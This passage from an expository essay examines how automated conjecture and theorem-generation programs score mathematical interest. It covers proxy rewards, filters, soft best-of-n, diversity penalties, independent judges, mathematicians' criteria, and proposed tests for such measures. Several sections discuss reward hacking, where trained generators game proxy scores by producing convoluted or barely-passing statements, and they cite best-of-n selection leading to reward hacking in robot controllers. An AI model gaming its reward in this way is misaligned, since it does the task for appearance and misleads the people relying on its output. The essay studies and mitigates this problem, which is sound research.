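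Requiring a statement to pass a separate cut-off on each score is safer than averaging them. With both cut-offs at 1 in 100, the program keeps about 12 interesting statements, slightly fewer than with averaging. But if the family has no advantage on the second score, only about ten of its 999 members pass, and the interesting share is still about 10 percent. The share falls to about 1.1 percent if the family has an advantage on both scores.

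Bailey and colleagues multiply the difficulty reward by the Guide score, which has a similar effect. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, and a convoluted problem gets 0.875 for difficulty and 0 from the Guide, while a natural one gets 0.25 and 0.5. Adding the two numbers ranks the convoluted problem higher, at 0.875 to 0.75, but multiplying them ranks the natural one higher, at 0.125 to 0.

### Filters instead of rewards

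A proxy can also be used only to filter out bad results. Raising a statement's score after it passes the filter has no further benefit, so the filter doesn't push the program towards extreme values. STP's elegancy filter uses the proof/statement ratio in this way.

A filter acts as a reward if the generator learns from what passes. STP trains its conjecturer only on conjectures that pass its filters, so the conjecturer could learn to produce conjectures that barely pass.

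The surest way to prevent this gaming is to leave the generator untrained. Bailey and colleagues tried this by keeping their conjecturer fixed. The prover did better than with no conjecturer, but worse than with a trained one, even when the trained one had no Guide and its problems became convoluted. The prover soon mastered the kinds of problem the fixed conjecturer could offer, and then had little left to learn. In this experiment, preventing the gaming hurt the prover more than the gaming did. Someone looking for theorems worth reading, rather than training a prover, might still prefer the untrained generator.

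### Weaker selection

If strict selection does harm beyond some point, a program can select less strictly. Khalaf and colleagues study a method called soft best-of-n, which chooses among n candidates at random but favours higher scores:

probability of choosing candidate i = e^(λ × score of i) / (sum of e^(λ × score) over all n candidates)

A λ of 0 makes every candidate equally likely to be chosen, and a very large λ makes the highest-scoring one almost certain to be chosen. For three theorems with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent when λ is 1, and about 95, 5 and 0 percent when λ is 3.

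Khalaf and colleagues found that this reduces the damage from misleading scores if λ is well chosen, but choosing λ well requires examples whose true quality is known. Evidence from robotics is less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied a robot controller that chose among 75 candidate actions. Without selection, the controller completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. The better soft settings raised this by about 8 to 9 points, while very soft selection lost most of the gain. No setting was best on every measure and for every type of error, and the paper describes the method as a modest mitigation.

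Finding the right setting may be especially laborious in mathematics because interesting statements are rare. In the table with the dull family, the best cut-off gives an interesting share of 1.2 percent and the strictest gives 0.4 percent. A mathematician who read 1,000 statements at each cut-off would expect about 12 interesting ones at the best and 4 at the strictest, which is barely enough to tell the two apart. A softer setting also doesn't make the extra statements worth reading.

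### Penalties for similar results

A program can penalise results that resemble ones it already has, so that a single family cannot fill the ranking, but resemblance is hard to measure. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Zero, a self-play system that penalises similarly worded questions in the same batch. As training went on, the questions increasingly repeated the same reasoning, both within each round and across rounds, even though the falling penalty suggested growing variety. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits may need the same equations as one about cars and wheels.

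R-Diverse translates each question into a short computer program with generic variable names and compares the programs. It also stores questions from earlier rounds. After three rounds of training, a small language model averaged 50.7 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks with R-Diverse and 49.1 percent with R-Zero. R-Diverse reached 52.6 percent after five rounds, whereas R-Zero usually stops improving or gets worse after three. These scores show that R-Diverse's questions were better for training, but they don't measure whether the questions were more interesting.

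Chen and Li propose measuring how closely two theorems in their graph resemble each other by comparing where random walks from each tend to end up. Their conjecturer favours neighbouring theorems whose walks overlap little. This could spread a search over more of mathematics than comparing the theorems' wording would.

Comparing proofs or methods in this way should group the statements about proofs of 0 = 1, since they differ only in the value of k. The penalty would still leave one member of every dull family, and the number of families is unlimited. It could also discourage worthwhile work on statements that look alike. For example, the Poincaré conjecture, which gives conditions for a space to be a sphere, needed very different arguments in dimension three, dimension four and higher dimensions.

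### A fresh judge

Selecting the results that score highest favours those whose scores overestimate how interesting they are. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who has overestimated the item's value. A judge that took no part in the selection can give a fairer estimate, provided its errors are independent of those in the original score. If the judge rates the results as much less interesting than their original scores suggested, the program has probably been selecting for errors in the score.

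The judge remains an independent check only while the program doesn't learn from its judgments. Bailey and colleagues kept their Guide fixed during training, and this was enough to prevent the collapse they had observed. They doubt it will be enough for the hardest problems, because the kinds of problem that help the prover will change as it improves. They suggest training the Guide on which problems lead to solutions. That would keep its standards up to date but also tie them to usefulness for the prover, which is itself a proxy.

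A second language model may share the first one's errors, since Gangloff's two judges gave very similar ratings. A mathematician is less likely to share them but can read far fewer statements. In the first illustration, the mathematician would have to read about 91 statements for each interesting one, or about nine if the statements had first passed two filters with independent errors.

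## What would count as judging mathematical interest well?

After a program filters its statements, a mathematician still has to read the rest and decide which are interesting. Several well-known mathematicians have written about how they decide this. Their accounts overlap, but they conflict often enough that no single score could be consistent with all of them.

### What mathematicians say they value

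Henri Poincaré argued in *Science et méthode* (1908) that creating mathematics is largely a matter of selection. Anyone can combine known facts in new ways, but nearly all the combinations are useless, and Gangloff cites his remark that to create is to avoid making those. Poincaré prized combinations that show an unexpected relationship between known facts, especially facts from distant fields. He also believed that mathematicians make much of this selection unconsciously, guided by a sense of beauty. *Beauty in Mathematics* quotes him calling this sense a "true aesthetic feeling that all real mathematicians know". If he was right, mathematicians may be able to choose good theorems without fully being able to explain their choices.

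In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy says that a serious theorem has generality, meaning that its ideas turn up in many other parts of mathematics, and depth, meaning roughly that it rests on many layers of earlier ideas. One of his examples of a theorem with neither concerns reversing digits: 8712 is 4 times 2178, 9801 is 9 times 1089, and no other four-digit number is a multiple of its reversal in this way. Hardy thought this would suit a puzzle column. He also thought a theorem could be too general, since a property that nearly everything shares is rarely exciting.

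Timothy Gowers described a deeper disagreement in his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000). MacIver (2019) explains in *Why don't I understand combinatorics?* that Gowers sorts mathematicians by which of two statements they find more convincing. Theory-builders think the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, while problem-solvers think the point of understanding mathematics is to solve problems better. A problem-solver might well prefer a paper that slightly improves a bound people have worked on for decades, and a theory-builder one that introduces a definition uniting three known theorems but proves nothing new.

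MacTutor's *Quotations Timothy Gowers* quotes Gowers as saying that mathematics obviously needs both cultures. He adds that in fields such as algebraic number theory, someone who spends years alone on a problem may solve it only after others have stopped caring about it. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, a blog post named after Gowers's essay, the philosopher Corfield (2007) noticed that the aesthetic on Terence Tao's blog differed from the one his own readers mostly admired. He also warned against taking the two labels too literally.

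Tao's essay *What is good mathematics?* (2007) lists about twenty kinds of good mathematics, including good problem-solving, good theory, good exposition and good taste in choosing goals. He doubted that anyone could rank them on a single scale. He also warned that a field can decay by pursuing one of them alone, for example by generalising and refining results for their own sake. A program that optimises a proxy does something close to this. His main example of good mathematics is Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Much of its value lies in the connections its various proofs revealed between distant fields, most of which a score based on the statement and its first proof would miss.

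Two mathematicians can also draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. Wells (1990) describes a questionnaire in which mathematicians scored theorems for beauty. David Singmaster marked one theorem down because it has no simple proof, while Wells marked it up because he thought this showed the theorem's depth.

Even a perfect ranking of theorems would cover only some of what mathematicians mean by "interesting" and "important". Tanswell and Inglis (2025), in *Interesting and Important Mathematics*, looked at 4,423 uses of "interesting" and 6,501 uses of "important" in 5,087 papers, and found that mathematicians apply these words to a wide variety of things besides definitions, theorems and proofs.

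### Asking people about geometry

Pedro Quaresma and Pierluigi Graziani have tried to collect such opinions systematically. They set out the plan with Nicoletti in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024). Theorem-finding programs already filter their output by measures such as the number of symbols in a formula, but nobody had checked these filters against the opinions of a large group of experts. The plan covers only geometry, partly because opinions about all of mathematics might vary too much to be useful. It counts both schoolteachers and university mathematicians as experts.

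In their first questionnaire, Quaresma and colleagues ask people to describe an occasion when they called a geometric theorem interesting, then to list at least five theorems they find interesting and five they don't, with at least five adjectives to explain each choice. They started with the authors at a 2023 conference on automated geometry and planned to recruit more people through their own contacts. In a planned second survey, different experts would say whether they find particular theorems interesting, and how far they agree that a given characteristic is the reason.

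Mathematicians, educators and students answered the survey, according to a 2025 abstract for CADE, a conference on automated deduction. In their explanations, they mentioned simplicity, elegance, surprise, utility and conceptual depth. Quaresma and Graziani published a journal article on the survey in 2026.

These five qualities agree well with what Poincaré, Hardy and Tao wrote, which is some evidence that the three mathematicians' criteria are not personal quirks. The list gives no guidance for when the criteria conflict, as simplicity and depth did for Singmaster and Wells. People asked for five adjectives per theorem may also fall back on standard words of praise. If Poincaré was right that much of the selection is unconscious, the adjectives might not describe what guided the choice.

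Quaresma and Graziani next plan to generate a formal proof of each theorem that people named as interesting and measure the proof's structure. This could show whether qualities like depth correspond to measurable features of a proof. But they would need to do the same for the theorems people called uninteresting, since otherwise any pattern they found might be common to proofs of geometric theorems in general.

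Quaresma and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every theorem-producing program, whether it produces interesting theorems. They use Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide a question about what programs recognise or produce unless the answer is the same for every program. They conclude that the search for interesting theorems has to rely on heuristics. This conclusion seems too strong. By the same argument, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever produce n + 0 = n, yet that formula is easy to recognise when it appears. The result means that nobody can certify every discovery program in advance, but it doesn't settle how accurately one can judge individual theorems.

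### Which standard should decide?

Researchers need a standard to tell whether a measure judges interest well. The obvious one is the judgement of today's mathematicians, because they will read the results and researchers can ask them now. Gangloff defends a version of this view in which interest is always relative to a group at a particular time. On this view, the attention a fashionable subject gets is evidence of interest, because people really are more interested in it. An author's fame distorts that evidence by drawing attention to a theorem without making it more interesting.

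The main difficulty is that mathematicians can overlook good work. Hermann Grassmann published many of the ideas of linear algebra in 1844, and very few people read them for decades. A measure that agreed perfectly with the mathematicians of 1850 would have rated his book poorly. Agreement between groups doesn't fully solve this problem. Gangloff points out that people with the same education may share a preference because they learned it together. One can test more distant groups, but everyone in them is doing mathematics today.

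A later generation could correct such mistakes, which is the best argument for judging a result by what it leads to. Grassmann's work passes this test. So does number theory, which Hardy valued partly for being useless and which later became the basis of widely used encryption. But fruitfulness takes years to appear, and it depends on attention as well as merit, because mathematicians can't build on a good lemma they haven't read.

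A measure based only on the structure of proofs would work even on mathematics no person has studied, and fame couldn't bias it. But if it ranked a theorem highly and no mathematician ever found that theorem interesting or useful, it is hard to see what would show that the measure was right. Barkeshli and colleagues, who explore such measures, compare the history of mathematics to evolution, where natural laws limit what can happen but chance events still matter, and they do not assume that mathematics had to develop as it did. Their ten criteria for a discovery agent include independent checks on its choices, such as human evaluation.

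The judgement of mathematicians who have had time to study a result seems the best starting point for evaluating a program that chooses what people read. Later use of the result can show where they were wrong. A structural measure would deserve trust if it predicted either their judgement or later use, especially in areas it was not designed around.

### Tests that a measure should pass

A good measure should predict choices that people make after its data ends. Researchers could score a large collection of new results, keep the scores secret for three years and then see which results other people had built on. The collection has to be large because people build on few results. If they build on 5 percent of 200 results, an AUROC of 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.19. With 1,000 results, the margin falls to about 0.08. Researchers could also pay mathematicians to spend a day on results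 picked at random, so that low-scoring ones get a fair chance. Gangloff has run simpler versions of the prediction test with Mathlib's lists and with citations, but many of the theorems later added to the lists were already famous.

The measure should also rank the right statement above close variants. Gangloff tested this too, and the features did little better than chance on kinds of variant they had not been fitted to. But a language model wrote those variants, and the study assumed the version in Mathlib was the right one. A better experiment would use cases where a mathematician first proved one version of a theorem and later replaced it with another. Experts would choose between the two without knowing which came first, and the measure would have to match their choices without using the surrounding text.

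Researchers could test whether a measure rejects rubbish by hiding disguised identities, arbitrary calculations and claims padded with needless conditions among real theorems, then counting how many of these planted results receive high scores. Someone other than the measure's designers should write them, since designers can easily filter out tricks they already know about. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 get through, researchers would have to plant about 3,000 and see none pass. The real theorems should include some with short proofs, so that a measure can't succeed by rejecting everything that looks easy. So far, researchers have only run small versions of this test. Mishra and colleagues included the dull control "28 + 13", and Gangloff's variants included trivial rewordings.

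A measure that passes all of these tests may still be unsafe to optimise. To check, researchers would train a program to score well on the measure and save its best 100 results at each of three stages, before training, after a little training and after a lot. Mathematicians would rate all 300 without knowing which stage each came from. If their ratings fall while the program's scores keep rising, the measure has failed. The average rating matters more here than the correlation between ratings and scores, because Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that this correlation can vanish while quality is still improving.

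Bailey and colleagues came close to this experiment when they trained a conjecturer with and without their Guide. They measured the form of its problems and how much the problems helped a prover, but not whether mathematicians found them interesting.

A measure should also give reasons that an expert can check. An expert can check "this lemma shortens these five proofs", but "this is a deep result" could be said of almost anything. Barkeshli and colleagues also ask for reasons, but would accept a number as a reason, such as how much a theorem compresses other proofs. A reason may be true but have had no effect on the score. To test for this, researchers could change the theorem so that the reason no longer applies and see whether the score falls. They could also attach the reasons to the wrong theorems and see whether experts notice.

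Parts of this already exist. Kambhamettu and colleagues' referees must cite evidence that a reader can look up, though the mathematician in their study compared the conjectures themselves. Mishra and colleagues asked people at the International Mathematical Olympiad to rate four problems from past shortlists and explain each rating, and let them read the solution first if they wanted. The same format would work for research theorems, with the model's explanations mixed in with the human ones.

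Definitions need a different kind of test because their value shows when they are used. Researchers could give several provers the same computing time and copies of the same library, each with a different new definition added. One copy would get a placebo, a definition of similar length and complexity that nobody expects to be useful. A definition's value would be how much it helped with a fixed list of theorems chosen by someone else. A good measure would predict this value from a short trial. Ota and colleagues ran a similar test with theorems by giving language models their program's library, but they compared it with no library instead of a placebo. Gangloff's historical test found that a definition's form is almost no help in predicting its future use, so a measure that includes no data on use would probably fail.

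### The tests applied to the primes

Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes illustrates what these tests require. The table lists the theorem, a dull special case, a needless generalisation and a generalisation that mathematicians value.

| Statement | Relation to Euclid's theorem |
|---|---|
| There are infinitely many primes. | The theorem itself |
| There is a prime greater than 1,000,000. | A special case |
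| For every whole number k ≥ 1, infinitely many numbers are kth powers of primes. | The same as Euclid's theorem when k = 1 |
| If a and d have no common factor, the sequence a, a + d, a + 2d, … contains infinitely many primes. | The same as Euclid's theorem when a = d = 1 |

Simple preferences give poor results here. A measure that favours short statements may select the special case, because it makes a claim about one number instead of every number. A measure that favours generality may select the statement about kth powers, although it follows from Euclid's theorem in one line because different primes have different kth powers. But penalising all generalisations would also reject the last statement, Dirichlet's theorem, which needed substantial new ideas.

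The proof/statement ratio depends on the order in which a program finds the results. A program can prove the special case directly by dividing 1,000,003 by each of the 168 primes below 1,000 and finding that none divides it exactly. This proof is longer than Euclid's, so the special case would probably have the higher ratio. Once Euclid's theorem is in the library, the special case has a one-line proof and its ratio falls sharply.

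The planted test could replace 1,000,000 with thousands of other numbers. A good measure would reject all the resulting statements and keep Euclid's theorem, so a program trained on it would gain nothing by changing one million to two million. Forecasting is no use here because every language model's training data includes the fact that Euclid's theorem is important. Replacing the word "prime" with an invented name, as Kasaura and colleagues did for their topological concepts, would not help much because the definition is so familiar.

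A good reason for choosing Euclid's theorem is that its proof shows how to find a prime missing from any finite list of primes. An expert can check this, and can confirm that the special case adds nothing to the theorem. The special case might still interest a class that has just learned to test numbers for primality. Quaresma and colleagues would call this a local reason, and they cite Euclid's theorem as an example of a theorem that is interesting for global reasons, because of its role in mathematics as a whole.

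The needless generalisation also shows why definitions should have a separate test. The statement about kth powers is dull, but the concept of a prime power is valuable. For example, a finite field with q elements exists exactly when q is a prime power, which is why Tsoukalas and colleagues could use one with 27 elements. A program that discarded the concept along with the theorem would have made a mistake that it could not have detected from the theorem alone.
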